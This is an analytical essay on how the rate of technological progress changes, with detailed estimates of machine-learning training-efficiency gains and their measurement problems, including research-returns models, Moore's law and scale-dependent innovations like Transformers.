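Some fast progress comes from fixing a mistake. Suppose a field's methods normally improve by 1.3x a year, but everyone has been using a bad setting that wastes seven eighths of their computation. Someone notices, and the correction spreads evenly through the field over three years. The correction improves efficiency by 8x in total, or 2x a year, so measured efficiency improves by 2.6x a year during that time. The field keeps the 8x gain, but improvement then returns to 1.3x a year because the mistake can be fixed only once.

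The image-classification contest mentioned earlier probably included some progress of this kind, since entrants cut their costs partly by making fuller use of their chips. If a chip does useful work 20% of the time, fuller use can increase its output by at most a factor of five.

The best way to detect a correction is to apply it to the old method. If the old method then performs almost as well as the new one, most of the apparent progress came from removing waste. If the gain was a correction, groups that adopt it late should also improve about as much as early adopters did. But a field that changes its methods often will also make new mistakes, and fixing them could contribute to progress for a long time.

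### Research stops growing

The fifth mechanism concerns the effort behind the improvement. In a standard model from the economics of growth,

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β),

where A is efficiency, R is the amount of research each year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β describes how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as efficiency rises. (Neither is related to the λ and β in the earlier formula for accelerating progress in computing.) If β were zero, a constant amount of research would produce a constant rate of improvement forever. If β is positive, constant research produces slower and slower progress.

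For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In logarithmic terms, λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A, and so

steady growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is similar to Wright's law, with research in place of production. A search model can also produce the same relationship. If the chance that an attempt beats efficiency A is A^(−k), the best of n attempts will be around n^(1/k), so each doubling of attempts yields 1/k doublings of efficiency.

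With returns of 1.5, research that grows by 50% a year sustains an improvement of about 1.84x a year (1.5^1.5), while research that grows by 10% a year sustains only about 1.15x (1.1^1.5).

The change from one rate to the other is gradual. Suppose λ is 1 and research has been growing by 50% a year, then stops growing. The rate of improvement halves in about two and a half years, and after ten years efficiency is improving by only 1.13x a year. The total gain over the decade is about 11x, compared with 437x if research had kept growing. If research growth instead drops to 10%, efficiency is still improving by about 1.22x a year after a decade, and that rate continues to fall toward 1.15x. In either case, research growth slows before progress does, so figures on spending or staff could give a forecaster some warning.

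Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's estimates of the returns to research for five kinds of software. The other columns show what each estimate implies in the model.

| Field | Returns to research | Improvement if research grows 50% a year | If it grows 10% a year | Research growth needed to sustain 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.38x | 1.08x | 295% |
| Linear programming solvers | 1.1 | 1.56x | 1.11x | 171% |
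| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.76x | 1.14x | 119% |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 1.91x | 1.16x | 99% |
| Satisfiability (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 4.13x | 1.40x | 37% |

These estimates are rough. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, and its estimates for computer vision range from 0.8 to 2.4. Sustaining 3x annual improvement would require research effort to grow almost fourfold every year at the low end, and 58% a year at the high end.

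High returns do not guarantee fast progress, because research also has to grow. SAT solvers have the highest estimated returns of the five, but improved by only 5% to 15% a year in the contests that Grace studied. At returns of 3.5, research growth of 1.4% to 4% a year would account for this improvement.

The model itself may also be wrong. Erdil and Sevilla fitted a version of it to speedrunning records, and the fit was poor. Speedrunning isn't research in the usual sense, but its data are unusually complete, so the poor fit is hard to dismiss.

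### How much research Moore's law required

Computer chips are the best-known example of progress that depended on growing research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up semiconductor research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. They divided the total by the earnings of college graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, or growing by about 35% a year in logarithmic terms. Growth per researcher therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

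Chips were an unusually easy field to make progress in, even though productivity per researcher fell quickly. It fell quickly because the number of researchers rose so quickly. If λ is 1, β for chips is the decline in research productivity divided by the growth in performance, or 7/35 = 0.2, which implies returns to research of about 5. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.4 for the US economy as a whole.

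Under the model, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the doubling time would have stretched from two years to about eight by 2014. Transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold, compared with about three million-fold under steady two-year doubling. These figures depend on the formula holding for more than four decades, but they show how a trend that looks like a law of nature could depend on ever-larger research budgets.

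### Objections to this reading

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each adds a fixed number. Michael Webb, a co-author of Bloom et al., defended the percentage version at a conference that Slate Star Codex describes. He argued that a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller raises the number that fit on a chip by the same proportion, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million.

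This dispute matters less than it seems for forecasting yearly rates, because the relevant question is whether constant research can sustain constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to that question, and Bloom and colleagues say in their published reply that they were asking this question.

A more relevant objection is that the 18-fold increase is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues get 8-fold if they weight each company's research by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, and 352-fold if they do this for Intel and AMD alone. These figures imply returns to research of about 7 and 2.6 respectively. Guzey and colleagues show that further adjustments could remove the increase. They start from 8-fold, halve it because semiconductors now have many uses besides processors, and divide it by four, assuming that the most talented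 engineers have moved into software. They then halve it again because older companies may be more bureaucratic.

They offer this as a hypothetical exercise, and consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The talent adjustment is especially speculative, since dividing by wages already corrects for talent to the extent that better researchers earn more. The last adjustment is also different in kind from the others, because if bureaucracy makes research less productive, companies still have to spend more to maintain the same rate of improvement.

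*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the broader claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It found that US companies' patents per unit of research input increased over 45 years, while their growth declined after accounting for growth in their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. But a recent patent may represent a smaller advance than an older one, so the increase in patents per unit of research input doesn't show that technical progress has become easier. The finding also has little bearing on Moore's law, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on how well the chip sells.

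Scott Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that steady progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default expectation. If economic growth were proportional to the number of researchers, it would have risen from about 2% a year in 1930 to about 50% today. This supports a positive β in general, but gives little indication of its value in any particular field.

### What can sustain a fast rate

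New methods can restart progress after an old one runs out of easy improvements. They can also get around a limit. For example, programs that sort numbers by their digits avoid the limit on sorting by comparison. In a few of the speedrunning categories, progress suddenly went from slow to fast, though apparently never twice in the same category. Erdil and Sevilla also estimate that roughly one improvement in 50 on a machine-learning benchmark will be ten times as large as recent ones.

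Progress can also become easier before it becomes harder. Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of cancer research as years of life saved per publication, and found that it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. For publications of clinical trials, the number of years saved per publication fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

It is unclear whether new methods appear often enough to keep research productive overall. Bloom and colleagues tested this for the US economy, where new kinds of product should offset declines within old ones. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. But they measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues reply that total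 factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Technology is unlikely to have gone backwards in those years, so the test is weak.

Growing demand can fund growing research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this happened with chips, which have so many uses that companies kept investing even as each researcher achieved less. However, the faster research has to grow, the sooner it will run into a limit on money or people. Chip research grew at under 7% a year, so it took 43 years to increase 18-fold. A field with returns of 1.5 that improves by 3x a year needs its research to grow by 108% a year, or about 1,500-fold in a decade.

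A field can also improve because of advances in other fields. For example, an advance in materials science might improve chips without any extra spending by chip companies, which would raise measured research productivity in chips. A field's measured returns may therefore partly reflect progress elsewhere, and could fall if that progress slows.

Finally, some improvements speed up research itself. Engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips, for example. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency raises the effective amount of research by φ doublings. With no other growth in research, R is then proportional to A^φ, and the model becomes

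growth rate of A ∝ A^(λφ − β).

The rate stays constant if φ equals β/λ, which is one divided by the returns to research. If the returns are 1.5, φ must be two thirds. Progress still slows if φ is lower, though less than it would without the feedback, and accelerates if φ is higher, until something else limits it. Eth and Davidson analyse the extreme case in which AI systems do all the research on AI software.

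### Toward an average or toward zero

The five mechanisms lead to different long-run rates when nothing offsets them.

| Mechanism | Where the rate goes | Further improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or mathematical limit | Zero | Bounded |
| Easy improvements first, with steady effort | Zero | Unbounded in the research model; bounded if b is above 1 |
| Slowest component dominates | That component's rate | Depends on that component |
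| One-off correction ends | The field's underlying rate | Continues as before |
| Research growth slows | λ/β times the new growth of research | Unbounded, but slower |

None of these mechanisms automatically returns a technology to its long-run average. The end of a one-off correction comes closest, since the field goes back to the rate it had without the correction. A temporary surge in research can have the same effect if research later returns to its old growth rate. But if research stops growing, the rate of improvement falls toward zero. If a slowly improving component comes to dominate, the rate could settle well below anything in the technology's past.

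Hard-disk density, for example, has recently grown far more slowly than its long-run average. A forecaster who expects a return to the long-run average needs some reason to think that the fast period was a temporary rise above a pace the field can still maintain.

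## How fast machine learning has become more efficient

Published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves range from 1.7x to about 60x a year. They cover different years and tasks and use different methods, and the choice of method alone can change the result by a factor of ten or more. So an estimate of 3x a year up to 2023 and one of 16x a year since then would not be enough to show that progress had sped up.

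### Three ways to measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure efficiency gains is to train old and new designs to the same score and count the operations each uses. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers, mainly with public re-implementations of published designs, according to OpenAI's summary of their work. Researchers who run the models themselves control the conditions and have to guess very little. But this is expensive for large models, and it only works if developers have published their designs.

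Another method avoids the cost of training new models by using existing ones. The researcher picks a capability level, finds the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, and fits a line to the logarithms of those runs' sizes over time. If the smallest run took 10^25 operations in one January and 10^24 in the next, efficiency improved by 10x that year. This method requires few assumptions, but usually only a handful of models determine each line.

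A statistical model can use every model with known compute, date and test scores. In the simplest version,

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain in capability from each logarithmic unit of compute and b represents the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The result is very sensitive to k. If Δb is 0.3, for example, a k of 0.20 implies a gain of 4.5x a year, and a k of 0.12 implies 12x.

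In this approach, efficiency is the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, which economists also estimate as a remainder. It argues that the usual formula is wrong because better methods have mostly helped large training runs.

### The catch-up rate and the frontier rate

Better methods can reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability or make a new one possible. The catch-up rate is how fast that compute requirement falls. Anyone with reliable data on compute and test scores can measure it.

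The frontier rate is how fast better methods raise what the most capable models achieve with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate what the old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

If each new method reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, the two rates would be equal. Catch-up may be faster partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho explains for Epoch AI that distillation reduces the compute needed to match the larger model, but does not let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute. Developers who are catching up also know that the target is achievable and may be able to copy published methods.

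Catch-up rates also leave out the progress needed to reach a capability for the first time. Hernandez and Brown suggest that algorithmic breakthroughs may reduce the resources required from an infeasible level to a high one before anyone starts measuring. They think new capabilities generally represent more conceptual progress than the efficiency gains that follow.

### Estimates for the years up to 2023

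Hernandez and Brown's 44x gain in image classification did not slow down over the seven years they studied. OpenAI's dates and compute figures imply that efficiency improved by about 1.9x a year from 2012 to 2014, 1.4x a year from 2014 to early 2017, and 1.9x a year from then until 2019.

Efficiency improved faster on some other tasks, over shorter periods. A translation system beat one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, an improvement of 3.9x a year. AlphaZero matched a Go program from a year earlier with an eighth of the compute. Three months after OpenAI trained its original system for the video game Dota 2, a retrained version surpassed it with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown had few data points for these tasks and did not know whether the trends would apply elsewhere.

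Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image classifiers. According to Epoch AI's summary of their work, they found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5x a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from four to 25 months, or from 8x to 1.4x a year.

They also pointed out that estimates based on a single target score, like Hernandez and Brown's, depend on how hard the target is. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods appear to save little. The same methods appear to save an enormous amount when the target is hard, because the old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. This alone could make estimates of the pace of progress differ by a factor of about ten.

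Ho and colleagues used data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted the next piece of text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of two to 22 months. This means efficiency improved 2.8x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 64x. Their preferred statistical model gave a halving time of 6.1 months, while combining the results of many statistical models gave 7.5 months.

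At that pace, efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The paper cautions that its data do not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Researchers in 2014 did not train models large enough for the comparison, so the total depends on extrapolation.

### Estimates for the years since 2023

Later studies mostly use benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 of them into a single capability scale covering 179 models. To estimate k, it uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within each family differ in size but use the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should reflect compute alone.

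The central estimate is that efficiency improved 6x a year among models that were the most capable at release. The LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families imply 5x and 4x, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x, a result the researchers could not explain and treated with suspicion. For the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the researchers calculated a rate of 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x.

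Aaron Scher estimated much higher catch-up rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For a range of capability levels, he fitted lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least training compute. The median slope was a 16x reduction in compute a year, and an average using weights he chose by judgment was about 60x. He expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

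A different measure of capability gives a lower figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the "time horizon" of each model, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the growth of these horizons to estimate efficiency. The calculation is roughly as follows:

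- Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year.
- Within two families of models that used fixed methods, each logarithmic unit of compute raised the horizon by 0.454 units.
- Effective compute must therefore have grown at about 2.62 a year (1.19 / 0.454).
- Training compute grew at about 1.35, which leaves about 1.27 for better methods, or 3.5x a year.

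The 95% interval is 1.9x to 37x. The same calculation would give almost 8x a year if each unit of compute had raised the horizon by 0.35 units, and 1.9x a year if it had raised the horizon by 0.6 units.

Prices offer a check that does not require knowing how much compute went into training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. When they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3x a year.

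This rate is for running models, and the rate for training them could differ. Hernandez and Brown found that the two rates were similar in image classification, where one design cut the computation needed to run an AlexNet-level classifier 18-fold in five years.

The largest of these datasets also suggests a rate of about 3x a year. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated progress shared across the industry from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between the first and last parts of the sample. The midpoints of those parts are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

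Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest score that models typically achieve with a given amount of compute in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. They fitted this ceiling to earlier models and checked it against later ones. On four of six benchmarks it still described the later models to within 2%, but in mathematics the ceiling kept rising. If efficiency were improving several-fold a year at every level of compute, the ceiling should have risen on most benchmarks, unless scores were already close to the maximum. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from ordinary models catching up with the best ones of their size.

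Reviews of this evidence reach different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get 2.5x. One of those estimates, about 1.1x a year, includes only gains that do not depend on the size of the training run, and it lowers the pooled figure. Ho's best guess of 10x is higher partly because he tries to include post-training, the training developers do after pre-training.

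| Source | Years | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–19 | Image classifiers, run again | 1.7x | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Up to 2022 | Image classifiers, statistical model | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–23 | Language models, statistical model | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–25 | Time horizons, statistical model | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x (95%) |
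| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–25 | MMLU-Pro, statistical model | About 3.5x | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–25 | Prices of running open models | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks, statistical model | 6x | 1x–50x (across families) |
| MIRI (Scher) | 2023–25 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16x or 60x | 2x–200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |
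| Tadepalli | Mixed | Four earlier estimates | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Recent | Judgment | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

### Why the cheapest models give the highest rates

The rate of progress estimated from Mertens and colleagues' data depends heavily on the method. Their figure of 3.5x a year describes shared progress. They also looked for the smallest training run that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score, which a model had first achieved by January 2023. The compute required fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The sample ends 2.2 years after that first model, so these declines are equivalent to at least 6x and 59x a year. Estimates from this one dataset therefore range from close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8x to close to Scher's 60x.

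Some of this gap is real, because a developer who wants to match a capability with less compute will copy the most efficient methods and ignore the rest. But selecting the most efficient models also exaggerates the gain, as does picking the fastest of many technologies. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th, even after accounting for developer and release date. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, the best of 100 models will be about four times as efficient as the best of ten. A line through the most efficient models would then show a fourfold gain as the sample grew from ten to 100, even if methods had not improved.

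Errors in the compute estimates make this worse. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, the model is likely to become the new record and steepen the trend line. Unless the model was the first to reach that capability, an overestimate usually has no effect, because the model won't be among those that used the least compute.

### What the newer estimates count

Older and newer estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The older estimate, by Ho and colleagues, measured only pre-training. Benchmark scores also reflect gains from post-training, in which developers might reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems.

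Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved efficiency by roughly 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If a gain like that arrived in a single year on top of steady progress of 3x a year, measured efficiency would improve 30x that year, and the rate could then return to 3x.

The newer estimates often include the gains from these methods but not all the compute they require. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use in post-training. When they distil a model, the published figure usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which is not included in measures of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising by 3x to 18x a year, partly because of longer reasoning, even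 as the price of achieving any given score fell.

### Unequal developers, small samples and benchmark tuning

Statistical models often assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho made this assumption in one of his own papers and admits that it is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the estimates in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

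The direction of the error depends on which developers use the most compute. If they also have the best methods, the model attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, which makes k too high and the efficiency gain too low. If they use more compute to make up for poor methods, the error goes the other way. Lines fitted through the models that reach a given capability with the least compute have a related problem. When an inefficient developer is the first to reach a capability, the next one to match it can appear to have made years of progress in a few months.

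Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. These figures are hard to treat as measures of the general quality of each company's methods, because Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data, which developers generate with other models and can aim at the skills that benchmarks test.

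Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. The three LLaMA families that determine k in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contain only 12 models. At one of Scher's capability levels, the fitted line implies a gain of 30,000x a year. The pre-training estimates that Ho reviewed range from about 1.1x to 300x, including error bars.

Tuning to benchmarks probably biases the estimates upward, as it can for optimisation solvers. Developers can train on material similar to the tests, which raises scores faster than general ability. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress over the same period was 11x on a mathematics benchmark and 7.5x on MMLU-Pro, and suspected that some developers had targeted mathematics. Ho thinks this bias should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent, but he could not quantify the bias.

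### Whether efficiency gains have sped up or slowed down

The rates in the table are mostly higher for later years, but comparing years with the same method is more informative. Ho and colleagues did this by allowing the rate to change once, testing the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 separately as the date of the change. Progress was faster after each date, though usually only slightly, and the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said their test could easily have missed a smaller one.

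Later studies that measure typical progress find similar rates. Data from Mertens and colleagues imply a rate of 3.5x a year for 2022 to 2025, close to the 2.8x that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. Whitfill and colleagues also get 3.5x, and prices imply about 3.2x. These studies use different measures of capability and could be wrong in different ways, but their results are consistent with a roughly constant rate of about 3x a year for language models.

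None of the estimates shows the rate falling toward a slower long-run trend, but the data would not reliably reveal such a fall. Most of the intervals in the table contain both 4x and 2x a year, so even a halving of the logarithmic rate could go undetected. Studies that cover the period since 2023 also have only two or three years of data, while Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as the record lengthened, up to 16 years.

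### Faster growth in capability

The best evidence of an acceleration comes from measures of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the following six months.

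On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the tests cannot establish the new rate precisely.

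WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent post-training. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reward a model for correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

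*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar change with simpler methods. Its capability score for the best models rose by 0.352 a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 a year after that. However, its detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when tested on simulated data with no acceleration.

Capability can speed up without any change in efficiency, because it also depends on how much compute developers use. In the statistical model described above,

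growth in capability = k × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency),

with both growth rates on the right in logarithmic terms. Suppose that k stays at 0.168, the average for the LLaMA families, and that training compute grows fourfold a year, or 1.39 in logarithmic terms. Capability growth of 0.352 then implies that efficiency improved by about 2x a year before April 2024, and growth of 0.689 implies about 15x a year since. If efficiency had instead kept improving at 2x, training compute would have had to grow about 30-fold a year to produce the same acceleration.

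Training compute has not grown nearly that fast. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. But the 15x figure assumes that k has not changed, and reasoning models may gain more from each unit of training compute than the LLaMA models did. Reasoning models also use extra computation each time they answer, which users have to pay for. The resulting improvement still counts as a gain under the strict definition of training efficiency.

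## What the measured efficiency gains consist of

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency had improved by 10x a year throughout, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

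If Ho is right, measured progress can be fast without a steady supply of new algorithms, though it might require growing training runs or a continuing supply of better data.

### Swapping old parts into a new model

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one word fragment at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer, introduced that year, uses a mechanism called attention to compare the word fragments in a passage directly with each other.

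In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained a very small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word-fragment, so lower is better.)

Most components made little difference. Changing where the network rescales its internal values raised efficiency 1.87x, and a newer way of encoding word order raised it 1.44x. A newer activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input, raised it 1.17x. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%. The researchers also noticed that papers proposing an innovation tend to report larger gains than later papers comparing several innovations.

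The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from four of these changes gives about 3.4x, but reversing all four together multiplied the compute needed by only 1.33. An old part may do more harm in a modern design than in its original one. Combining the published gains of individual innovations would therefore overstate progress.

All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave an efficiency gain of 6.3x. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of less than 100x at this scale, even after allowing for innovations they did not test, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

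Small models may not reveal how much architectures differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between carefully tuned architectures can nearly disappear even at 1.3 billion parameters, about 360 times the size of the model in these tests.

### How a steeper curve looks like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 6.3x as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, but 26x as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16. The other changes they tested at several sizes reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at each size.

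On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, each method is a rising line. An innovation that halves the compute needed at every scale shifts the line left by the same distance everywhere. A scale-dependent innovation makes the line steeper, so the horizontal gap between the old and new lines widens as compute increases. If developers switch to the steeper line once and then train larger models every year, their efficiency relative to the old line improves every year, even without further innovations.

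The algebra gives the size of the effect. Suppose that loss falls with training compute C according to

loss = (unavoidable loss) + A · C^(−a),

where a larger exponent a means a steeper curve. If the old method has exponent a and the new one has exponent b, matching a new model trained with compute C takes an amount of old-style compute proportional to C^(b/a). The saving is therefore proportional to C^(b/a − 1), and so

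apparent growth of efficiency = (b/a − 1) × growth of training compute,

with both growth rates in logarithmic terms. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so b/a − 1 is about 0.39, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. When training compute grows 4.2x a year, efficiency appears to improve by about 1.7x a year. Gundlach and colleagues' own figure is 1.63x.

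That figure depends entirely on the baseline. The paper gives the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word fragment passes through only part of the network. It assumes that this design needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at every scale. Efficiency in this series improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the saving over them is always 2x.

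A modern scaling curve already includes everything a developer gains by training a larger Transformer, so a forecaster who uses that curve and then adds a yearly efficiency gain measured against LSTMs counts the Transformer's advantage twice.

Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs also does not reduce the compute needed to match a particular Transformer's performance. Once developers use Transformers, the compute needed falls only if they find better methods or better data.

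### Two innovations and a long extrapolation

The other strongly scale-dependent change corrected earlier advice on how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model named Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

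Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that following the older advice wasted compute by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 7 at 10^23 and 46 at 10^25. The calculated gain from the correction therefore keeps growing as training runs get larger, even though nobody has to keep following the older advice.

They extrapolated both effects to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they treat as the scale of leading models in 2025. The total gain over an LSTM is 21,400x. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction for almost 10, and everything else for about 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 91% of the gain. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a gain of 2.23x a year, or 6,930x in total, which is about a third of Ho and colleagues' total.

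If compute stays at 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400x gain shrinks to 155x and the doubling time lengthens from about seven months to 13, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). The switch to Transformers, which happened once, still accounts for nearly all of the 155x. Everything else contributes 2.5x, or 12% a year over eight years.

Ho objects mainly to the length of the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the conclusions concern models trained with 10^23, so the fitted lines extend more than five orders of magnitude past the data. Small errors in slope therefore have large effects. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts from a revised estimate of 3,360x for 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves must match the results at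 10^16 FLOP. Without that condition, the range is 17x to 2.16 million x.

The LSTM's slope could also be wrong because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure, much worse for Transformers until they found settings that removed most of the difference.

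Earlier research is mixed. A study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also found a steeper curve for Transformers, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference between Transformers and hybrids that were part LSTM.

On the other hand, the paper may have missed some scale dependence. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. One estimates a 7x saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. The estimates differ, but both exceed the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

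The two innovations remain the largest source of progress throughout the sensitivity analysis. That conclusion is more secure than any estimate of total progress, but it still depends on the curves staying straight far beyond the range tested in the experiments.

### An earlier test on a small GPT-2

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to separate these kinds of innovation. Josephson's team used a GPT-2 model with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the original's size. Three advances that they expected to help at any scale together produced a gain of about 3.5x. One of the three, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so it isn't strictly a gain in training compute.

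*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also tests advances that the team expected to help only at large scale, all of which change the attention mechanism. One is multi-query attention, which cuts the memory a model needs and so matters mostly when the model is large. The paper reports that these advances at best made no difference to the small model and at worst slightly harmed it.

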